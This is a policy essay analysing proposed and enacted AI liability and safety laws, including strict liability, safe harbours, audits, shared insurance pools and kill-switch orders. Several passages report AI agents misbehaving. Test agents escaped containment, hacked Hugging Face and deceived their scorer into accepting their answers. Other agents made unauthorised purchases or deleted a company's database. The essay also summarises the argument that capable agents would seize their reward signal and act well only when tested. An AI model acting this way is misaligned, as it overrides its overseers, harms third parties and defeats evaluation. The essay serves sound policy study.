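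The exemption is harder to justify for a large deployer. In the plane ticket example, putting all the liability on the developer led to better training when a confirmation prompt would have been cheaper and more effective. The ARCH Act makes this problem worse because the developer could not require careless deployers to reimburse it, though the risk of negligence claims would still give deployers some reason to be careful. In a statement to senators, the Institute for Law & AI recommended that Congress consider only "some limitations" on powerful developers' use of indemnities. That would leave room for a clause requiring a bank to pay if it had switched off the safeguards.

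### Open-weight models

The objection about control is strongest for open-weight models, since their developers cannot monitor or withdraw them after release. These developers also earn no user fees that could cover the cost of accidents.

The ARCH Act would make the developer of an open-weight model strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after release, including those caused by versions that other people had altered. The limits on foreseeability and time seem to favour open models, since the Act's general rule covers all catastrophic harm. But the bill does not state that the open-weight rule replaces the general one, so a victim could try to rely on both. The open-weight rule applies to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never fully defines.

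The foreseeability limit may not protect developers much. People have often removed the safeguards from open models, so a developer could hardly argue that it was unforeseeable that someone would do so and use the model for a cyberattack. The Act would exempt the person who removed the safeguards unless they were a frontier developer, although other laws would still apply.

If releasing a model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $50 billion catastrophe, the expected harm over five years is about $250 million. A company rich enough to pay the full damages would have to gain at least that much from giving the model away to justify the release. A company with $5 billion in assets would expect to lose only about $25 million, because it could not pay more than it has. The rule would therefore most discourage the companies best able to compensate victims. An American judgment against Moonshot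 AI, the maker of Kimi K3, would also be difficult to collect if the company's assets were in China.

A state law like the ARCH Act would probably stop some rich American companies from releasing their most capable models openly, while foreign and poorer companies would continue to do so. It would not affect smaller open models whose developers had never done a training run above the computing threshold. Fewer open releases would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used an open-weight model for its own investigation after commercial models had refused to help.

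Some supporters of strict liability would accept that loss. In a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, the legal researcher Mackenzie Arnold recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. For malicious use of stolen or openly released weights, Arnold suggested that Congress consider either strict liability or a duty to keep weights secure. That duty makes sense for stolen weights, but a company cannot secure weights it has published.

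### Useful models that nobody builds

Strict liability might also discourage developers from building models that would do more good than harm. But a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that developers should still be able to profit from a system whose social value exceeds its social cost, even after paying for the harm. Without liability, developers can profit from systems that leave society worse off.

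The reply assumes developers earn most of the value they create. Suppose a model is worth $120 million to society and causes $50 million in expected harm, but the developer earns only $40 million because most of the benefit goes to users and to researchers who build on its work. Society would gain a net $70 million, but a developer that paid for all the harm would lose $10 million and would not build the model. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, considers these "externalized benefits" important in deciding when developers should pay for misuse.

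Governments can deal with this by subsidising useful research and leaving developers to pay for the harm. The subsidies would cost public money but would not weaken developers' incentive to take care. The ARCH Act also reduces the problem by covering only catastrophes, so developers would not face strict liability under it for everyday mistakes. The CLAIM Act covers harm by agents in general, so it could affect many more products.

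### Causation remains to be proved

The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove fault when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove fault, but they must still show that a particular developer's model caused the harm.

Suppose a terrorist uses three companies' models and several textbooks to make a poison that kills 200 people. The victims' families would have to show which model supplied the crucial help and that the terrorist would have failed without it. The ARCH Act's rule that any contributor can owe the full amount would not help them, because it covers only developers who worked on the same model. The Act also has no equivalent of the EU directive's rules on disclosing evidence and presuming causation.

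The Institute for Law & AI commentary in which Weil defends tort law also argues that harm from AI will probably be traceable to particular systems and the people behind them, "though not perfectly so". The Hugging Face breach only partly supports this, because OpenAI itself found the evidence linking its agents to the attack. If OpenAI had kept no records or stayed silent, Hugging Face might have had a right to compensation without knowing whom to sue.

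## Limits on liability in exchange for safeguards: the RISE Act, SB 813 and nuclear power

The ARCH, CLAIM and SAFE AI bills would make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause. Other legislators have offered developers a safe harbour, which protects a firm from lawsuits if it meets stated conditions, such as publishing its product's known faults or passing an outside audit.

Haykel (2025) calls this approach the "carrot" in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The "stick" is ordinary liability, and the "net" is a fund that compensates victims regardless of who was at fault.

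Haykel finds that liability may not fully compensate victims who share the blame. In February 2025 Operator, an early OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of Washington Post reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without permission. Fowler had logged it in to his grocery account. If a court found Fowler and OpenAI equally at fault, he would recover half his money in 35 states and nothing in ten others, which bar claims by anyone who is at least 50% to blame. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, he would recover nothing even if he were only 1% to blame.

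Haykel wants courts to presume that a developer is liable if its agent departed from published good practice, unless the developer can prove otherwise. But little good practice for agents has been written down, and supporters of limits on liability hope that firms will help to write it in return for that protection.

### The RISE Act: immunity for disclosure

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It covers AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers, use when serving clients. Developers would be immune from civil claims over errors in these products, and the professional would be responsible for the result.

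To earn this immunity under the bill (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025), a developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them up to date. A model card describes the training data, tests, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. A model specification describes how the developer designed the product to behave. The developer may remove trade secrets from the specification only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each removal in writing. It must also tell professionals clearly how the product is known to fail and what it is suitable for.

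The immunity does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. A developer that releases a new version, or discovers a serious new way for the product to fail, has 30 days to update its documents. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. Suppose the developer of a bookkeeping agent learns on 1 March that the agent sometimes pays invoices twice, and on 20 March the agent pays an invoice twice for an accountant's client. The developer would still be immune even if it had told no one about the fault in those 19 days, unless a court considered its silence reckless.

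The bargain makes sense for advice that a professional reviews before acting on it. It suits agents less well, because an agent may have paid an invoice before the accountant reviews it. The immunity also covers claims by third parties. If an engineer's agent miscalculated the load on a balcony and the balcony fell on a passer-by, the passer-by could sue the engineer but not the developer. Compensation would then depend on whether the engineer's insurance covered mistakes by AI.

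The standard for the model card is also weak. A developer must describe its product at least as rigorously as "industry peers" do, so a card with little detail is enough if every developer publishes one like it. Haykel similarly warns that disclosure practices are too unsettled to support immunity.

### SB 813: how California's shield disappeared

In the version of California's SB 813 that state senator Jerry McNerney put forward in March 2025, the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Anyone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified product would have a complete defence, unless their misconduct was intentional.

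The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The certifying body might lose its approval, but no one would have to compensate the family.

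The committee's staff expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, and developers to do only what the certificate required. They also thought companies would avoid examining certified products too closely, because a company that knew of no danger was unlikely to be guilty of intentional misconduct. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

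McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the complete defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could overcome with evidence. The bill stalled that year, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to bring it back with a different kind of legal protection. By January 2026 the list of the bill's provisions included no legal protection. TechNet, an industry group that had also opposed the version with legal protection, now objected that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

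Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, published on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes audits voluntary and gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria for recognised auditors. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California wanted when they opposed the shield. They argued that a company should be free to tell a court it had met a standard, and that the court should decide whether the standard was good enough. Victims keep their claims under this approach, but companies have less reason to volunteer. An audit costs money, and if it finds a fault, it gives plaintiffs evidence.

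### The Ohio and Illinois bills

Fathom has promoted its model in other states too. Virginia ordered a study of it in April 2026 (Fathom, 2026), and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot.

Under HB 628, an Ohio bill from December 2025, courts would presume that a defendant was not liable for an injury involving a verified product, but only if the injury came from a risk that the auditor was licensed to verify and had verified (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). A cybersecurity certificate, for example, would not protect a developer whose agent gave a patient the wrong dose.

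To defeat the presumption, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant had committed one of several listed kinds of misconduct, and that this had caused the injury. The list includes recklessness, misleading the auditor, hiding newly discovered risks and ignoring the auditor's instructions, but not ordinary carelessness. A developer that dealt honestly with its auditor but tested its agent badly would therefore escape liability, unless the poor testing broke a promise to the auditor or a condition of the certificate.

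Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill would shield a frontier developer from liability if its model caused the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer must have published safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

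SB 3444 is almost the reverse of the ARCH Act. If a careful developer's model killed 150 people, the developer would owe full compensation under the ARCH Act and nothing under SB 3444. The Illinois threshold would also, oddly, protect a careless developer only if its model killed enough people. If the model killed 90, all 90 families could sue for negligence, but if it killed 100, none of the families could recover.

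OpenAI supported SB 3444, arguing that it would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would require incident reports and make developers liable for certain harms to children. Anat Lior told Munis that SB 3444 set the bar "very low", since the law on highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the defendant's state of mind. Gabriel Weil objected that developers would get near-total protection in return for very little. The bill required a public safety plan but had no means of enforcing it.

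On 6 July, Illinois enacted a different law, which requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| Design | What the firm does | What it gets | How it loses protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Publishes and updates documents | Immunity for errors in professional use | Recklessness, fraud, or a late update that causes harm |
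| SB 813, first version | Has its product certified | A complete defence for injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, as signed | Chooses to have an audit | Evidence for a court to weigh | Nothing to lose |
| Ohio HB 628 | Has specific risks verified | A presumption that it is not liable | Recklessness, or breaking faith with the auditor |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publishes safety and transparency reports | Immunity for the largest disasters | Intent or recklessness |

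### The nuclear precedent

The United States has capped liability for nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private companies had been reluctant to build reactors because insurers would cover only $60 million of a loss that might be many times larger. The Act capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, and the government promised to pay the $500 million above the insurance. Congress has since required the industry to pay the government's share. In 2024 it extended the Act to the end of 2065.

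Under the Act, the plant operator's cover pays for whoever is legally liable for an accident, so victims don't have to work out whether a faulty pump or a careless technician caused a release. If federal regulators declare the accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", defendants give up defences based on their own lack of fault or the victim's carelessness, which makes liability nearly strict. Regulators declined to make that declaration after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

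Each nuclear site must carry $500 million in private insurance. If damage exceeds that, the operators of all the country's roughly 95 reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, whichever plant had the accident. These contributions add about $15 billion, for a total of about $15.5 billion, and a surcharge for legal costs can raise the total above $16 billion. Because no operator must pay more than about $25 million per reactor in one year, collecting the full amount could take more than six years. Liability stops when the money runs out, and any further compensation depends on Congress.

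In *Duke Power* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the cap, partly because the law gave victims a guaranteed fund and made claims easier in return. The fund has been more than enough so far. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, and no accident has required operators to contribute to the pool. But compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has passed 10 trillion yen, several times the American limit.

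It is hard to tell whether Price-Anderson has made reactors safer, because federal regulators license and inspect every plant anyway. A cap by itself gives an operator less reason to prevent the worst accidents, but the shared pool gives operators more reason to prevent them, since each may have to pay for the others' mistakes. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. The pool was probably only one reason for creating the institute, since operators also feared stricter regulation and the loss of their own reactors.

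Critics call the cap a subsidy, since operators do not have to insure against harm above it. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell valued it in 1990 at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. All three figures depend on the probability of accidents that have almost never happened. Any estimate of the subsidy to AI developers would have the same problem, with a much shorter history to draw on.

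### A shared pool for AI developers

The firm in the earlier example has $5 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in harm. If ten such firms had to join a scheme like the nuclear one, each might carry $1 billion in insurance and have to contribute up to $4 billion toward damages from any member's accident. Victims of a $50 billion accident would then receive $41 billion instead of $5 billion.

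The scheme would not make the firm more careful. Each year, it would pay a fair insurance premium of $1 million and expect to contribute $4 million towards its own accidents. The total of $5 million equals its expected loss without the scheme, so it still would not spend $20 million on the precaution that removes the risk. But the other nine firms would together expect to pay $36 million a year for its accidents, so they would gain by making it take the precaution, even if they paid for it themselves.

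For that to work, the members need a way to inspect one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to show rivals their unreleased models, so they would need an independent inspector. The scheme would also have to be compulsory, because the safest firms would otherwise leave to avoid paying for the riskiest. It is also designed for one disaster at a time. If a technique that all ten firms used failed at all of them at once, each would need the money to compensate its own victims.

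A shared pool does little about everyday accidents, which ordinary compulsory insurance handles better. Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for certain AI uses and compare it to the insurance drivers must carry, which guarantees victims a minimum payment. A legislature would have to decide how to treat open-source agents like OpenClaw, whose volunteers might stop work if they had to buy a policy. It could require insurance only from businesses that deploy such an agent, but then accidents involving a private user's agent would be uninsured.

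Haykel's safety net would compensate victims directly. An American fund for vaccine injuries, financed by the industry, has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. A fund for harm from AI agents would need to check only that the harm occurred and belonged to a covered category. Haykel sees two main difficulties. There is little data for setting contributions, and companies may take less care if a common fund pays for their mistakes. He suggests starting with a narrow pilot, such as one covering unauthorised purchases by financial agents.

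Haykel also points to the American oil spill fund, which can pay victims first and then recover the money from the polluter. A similar fund could help with the unwanted plane tickets. Few buyers would sue over $1,200, but a fund that had compensated 1,000 of them could sue the deployer for $1.2 million.

### What developers should have to give in return

Suppose an agent causes an average of $10 million in harm a year, and a $3 million precaution would prevent $8 million of it. A liable developer buys the precaution because it then pays a total of $5 million instead of $10 million. Now suppose a $1 million audit gives the developer complete immunity. If the auditor requires the precaution, the developer spends $4 million and victims bear the remaining $2 million in harm. If not, the developer spends $1 million and victims bear the full $10 million.

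Under complete immunity, the agent is therefore only as safe as the auditor requires, which is a lot to ask of a new profession. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which industry groups opposing a related California bill in 2025 described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent". Haykel adds that an audit can become obsolete within weeks.

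Some of the bills contain partial remedies. SB 813 forbids recognised auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result. Ohio's bill limits protection to the risks the auditor examined, and the auditor would lose its licence if a verified product caused a material harm of that kind. Certificates should also expire when the developer changes the model.

Better audits would still leave victims with $2 million in losses. Compulsory insurance could cover those losses if the developer remained liable up to the amount of its policy and was protected only above it. The insurer would then lose money whenever the auditor's standard was too weak, so it would have a reason to demand more safeguards than certification required. The limit on liability would also make compulsory cover easier to buy, because no insurer will promise to pay an unlimited sum.

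Removing protection for recklessness covers the company that saw its self-driving cars were unsafe and used them anyway. But recklessness depends on what a company knew, so the exception rewards companies that avoid learning about risks. The exception needs to be paired with a duty to monitor the agent, investigate incidents and report new risks, and protection should lapse if the company doesn't. Ohio's bill already covers reporting, but its requirement of clear and convincing evidence is too strict because most of the evidence would be in the company's own files.

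Haykel describes three narrower shields. One covers a single setting, as the RISE Act does, and another caps damages. The third protects developers from claims by their customers but not by strangers, so the person on the gym waitlist and PocketOS's car-rental clients would keep whatever claims they have against the model's developer. This third shield is the fairest, since customers chose to use the agent. But it may not persuade many developers to accept an audit, because their contracts already protect them from most customer claims. Developers would gain more from protection against claims by strangers, who never agreed to take the risk.

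## Rules on building and releasing models: state laws and the federal bills

Ohio's HB 628 would let a developer decide whether an audit is worth the legal protection it brings. Regulation that imposes requirements in advance removes that choice, and the state can punish a developer for violating them even if no harm results.

The rules adopted or proposed by December 2026 range from requiring developers to publish a safety plan to banning them from building certain agents. Most cover only frontier developers and only catastrophic risk. American laws generally define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The PocketOS deletion and almost every other everyday accident fall below these thresholds.

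### Voluntary commitments

The mildest step a government can take is to ask companies for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed a set of these, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies may choose their auditors before they know what the standards require.

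The accord has no penalties. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) objects that the accord relies largely on companies policing themselves. Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations had told Senate leaders in a letter that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for mandatory audits and government-written safety standards.

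The accord's advantage is speed. If the companies keep their word, they will have auditors three months after signing, while the first audits any American state requires are more than a year away.

### Publish and report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Frontier developers of any size must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025) explains that the law also protects whistleblowers and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The maximum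 penalty is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

Each company writes its own framework, so these laws mostly enforce the company's own promises, and a developer can reduce its obligations by promising less. The fines are also small for these firms. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Publication may matter more than the fines, because a victim's lawyer can use a broken promise as evidence of carelessness. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on publishing and implementing such frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi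 (2026) expects California's choices in applying SB 53 to influence governance well beyond the state.

The EU's AI Act requires more. Makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Their makers must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion.

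### Independent audits

An outside auditor can check whether a company follows its framework. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require such audits every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

The federal FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would add a more thorough check. It sorts frontier developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

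A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor each year to check that it had followed the framework. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. Developers that breached either set of duties could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

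The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives licensed verifiers a reason to be strict even though developers pay them. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. Verifiers would have access to the developer's staff and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months.

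Verifiers judge protection "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model expected to bring $200 billion in benefits could pass even with $100 billion in expected harm. The people harmed might not be the ones who benefit. ARI also objected that the bill left the first decision on releasing a dangerous model to the developer, which has a strong incentive to release it.

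Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised bill still relies on independent verifiers, sets no binding federal safety standards and is the least prescriptive of three serious bills now before Congress.

### Approval and government evaluators

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let them release a model unless the government stops it. Independent organisations would test the models. In September, Schiff had backed independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the requirement to cover every company, not just those willing to accept it (Schiff (2026),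 in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions and put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before staff or the public used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also promises civil penalties and emergency powers.

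The draft's most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, require a developer to set and obey limits on how fast its models gain capabilities or on the inputs it uses to develop them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs look easier to enforce than limits on capability gains, because an inspector can count the chips in a training run, while developers and officials could disagree about whether a model had become twice as capable.

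Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If the length of tasks that agents can complete kept growing about tenfold a year, agents could complete tasks about 30 times as long by the time the evaluators started work.

### Orders to stop a model

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, addresses models that become dangerous while in use. It generally covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to keep the technical means to stop a model, cut off users and shut the system down completely. No company can do this with an open-weight model after publishing it. The Department of Homeland Security could order anything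 from slowing a model to switching it off. Companies would also have to report certain incidents and preserve evidence.

The House AI "kill switch" bill would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports the $20 million penalty as per violation, not per day. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill on the same subject, but senators expected none of the AI bills to move soon (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

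The July FRONTIER Act would also allow emergency orders. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for 90 days on a full finding. The developer could then demand a hearing where the government would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

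Anthropic has proposed almost the opposite procedure in a draft bill it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October. Evaluators would report a catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. According to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it.

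Under the FRONTIER Act, a model could be off while the two sides argued, whereas Anthropic's draft would keep it on until the judge had ruled. The risks favour acting first and reviewing quickly afterwards, because a wrong delay could lead to deaths, while a wrong order would interrupt users' service for some weeks.

There is still a case for involving a judge, because an administration could use an emergency power to punish a company it disliked. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft is the work of a company that the government has already targeted. Rep. Ted Lieu's office notes that the Commerce Department has used its export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic's draft would bar other federal agencies from suspending a model, which is partly why critics think it would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

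Critics also objected that the draft's evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete to sell the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators. The draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

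### Agents that nobody may build

All these rules assume that testing can show whether a model is safe. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, April 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell rejected that assumption for one class of system.

They were concerned with long-term planning agents, which are designed to choose plans by how well those plans serve a goal over a long time. Suppose a company trains such an agent to maximize a reward signal that humans control. The humans can withhold the signal or switch the agent off, so a sufficiently capable agent would collect more reward if it took control of the signal and stopped people from interfering. An agent that was better at planning would be more likely to succeed.

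A safety test cannot establish whether an agent would do this. Giving the agent a real opportunity to escape human control is dangerous, and without one, an agent clever enough to recognise the test can behave well until it is over. Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them, including powerful general models that a developer could turn into such agents with further training.

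Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had disputed the first step in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that training a system with rewards changes its habits, which may be harmless, but does not necessarily make it want reward. The Hugging Face breach gives Cohen and colleagues some support on this point, because the agents attacked another company mainly to learn how to satisfy the program that scored them. But the breach also weakens their argument about testing, at least for present models, because the agents misbehaved during a test and their developer found out.

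The boundary would also be hard to set, because a regulator would have to decide how long a "long time" is and how capable is too capable without the test results that normally inform such decisions. Cohen and colleagues propose that regulators estimate what resources a dangerous agent would require and forbid anything above that level. If the estimate is too low, the ban would cover useful agents that already do long tasks for paying customers, and if it is too high, the ban would come too late. A ban in one country would also do little if developers elsewhere kept building such agents.

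No legislature has adopted the proposal. Among the three main federal bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest with its limits on growth, though these would slow development rather than forbid a type of agent. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and ban superintelligent AI, with prison terms of up to 20 years, according to TechSpot.

### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

| Rule | Duty closest to the breach | Would it have applied in July 2026? |
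|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Hire an outside auditor | No, signed in September |
| California SB 53 | Follow the published framework; report critical incidents | Yes for the framework; doubtful for reporting |
| New York RAISE Act | Report critical incidents within 72 hours | No, not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit | No, audits begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Uncertain, because the Act largely exempts testing before release |
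| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Report loss of control within 72 hours; outside assessment of internal use | Yes, if in force |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Not to the test itself |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing before internal use | Probably, if in force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the means to stop a model; obey orders | Yes, if in force |

The doubt about SB 53 comes from its definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the breach hurt nobody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents spent most of their effort getting the scorer to accept their answers as honest work. A prosecutor might call that deception, but would find it harder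 to prove the greater catastrophic risk.

Under the FRONTIER Act, any loss of control over a frontier model would be reportable, even if it injured no one. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted this difference in the June draft that preceded the bill, and the July text keeps it. The bill does not define "loss of control", but agents that leave their test environment and break into another company's systems are a strong example.

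Even so, the reporting duty would have changed little in July. The 72 hours start when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. OpenAI's staff found the evidence on 20 July, so the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after the company told the public. The duty might have mattered more in May, when OpenAI's agents used a German wiki and RubyGems without permission. If OpenAI had recognised those events as losses of control, officials would have had a warning about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

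The kill switch bill has a similar weakness. Nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were attacking Hugging Face between 8 and 19 July, so nobody could have asked for an order to stop them. A duty to isolate and monitor agents during tests would have been more useful. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed to include such containment rules in the FRONTIER Act (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

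The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would have come too late, because it applies to release. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would test a model earlier, before the company used it internally. But any test of a model's hacking ability requires letting it try to hack, so a government evaluator would need a better-isolated test environment than OpenAI had.

### Smaller systems

Thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance, but computing power is an unreliable measure of danger. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 7 × 10²⁵ next year. It would then fall below the American threshold with the same abilities. The July FRONTIER Act makes this problem worse because it lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could bring a small, dangerous model back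 under the rules.

The thresholds also leave out most deployers. Cursor could offer the agent that deleted PocketOS's database without training a frontier model, and OpenClaw's developers wrote a program that runs on other companies' models.

Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write security standards for organisations that deploy agents. According to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), the standards would cover checking what agents do, evaluating their reliability, keeping an up-to-date inventory of them and recording their actions in logs that nobody can alter.

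The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but companies bidding for federal contracts would face pressure to follow them. They could still have legal effects, because a court could consult them as an official list of precautions when deciding whether a deployer took reasonable care. Good logs would also help victims who cannot otherwise show which agent harmed them.

### What regulators know and what waiting costs

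Developers know far more about their models than officials do. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the June draft puts CAISI's current budget at $15 million a year and proposes $100 million. To count as "very large" under the July bill, a developer must have spent at least $10 billion in three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an approval requirement can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers.

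Requiring approval also delays a model's benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, and that a three-month review has a 50% chance of preventing it. The review prevents $25 million in expected damage, so it does more harm than good if the delay costs users more than about $8 million a month. If the disaster would cost $5 trillion, the review prevents $2.5 billion in expected damage, which can justify a delay that costs users $800 million a month.

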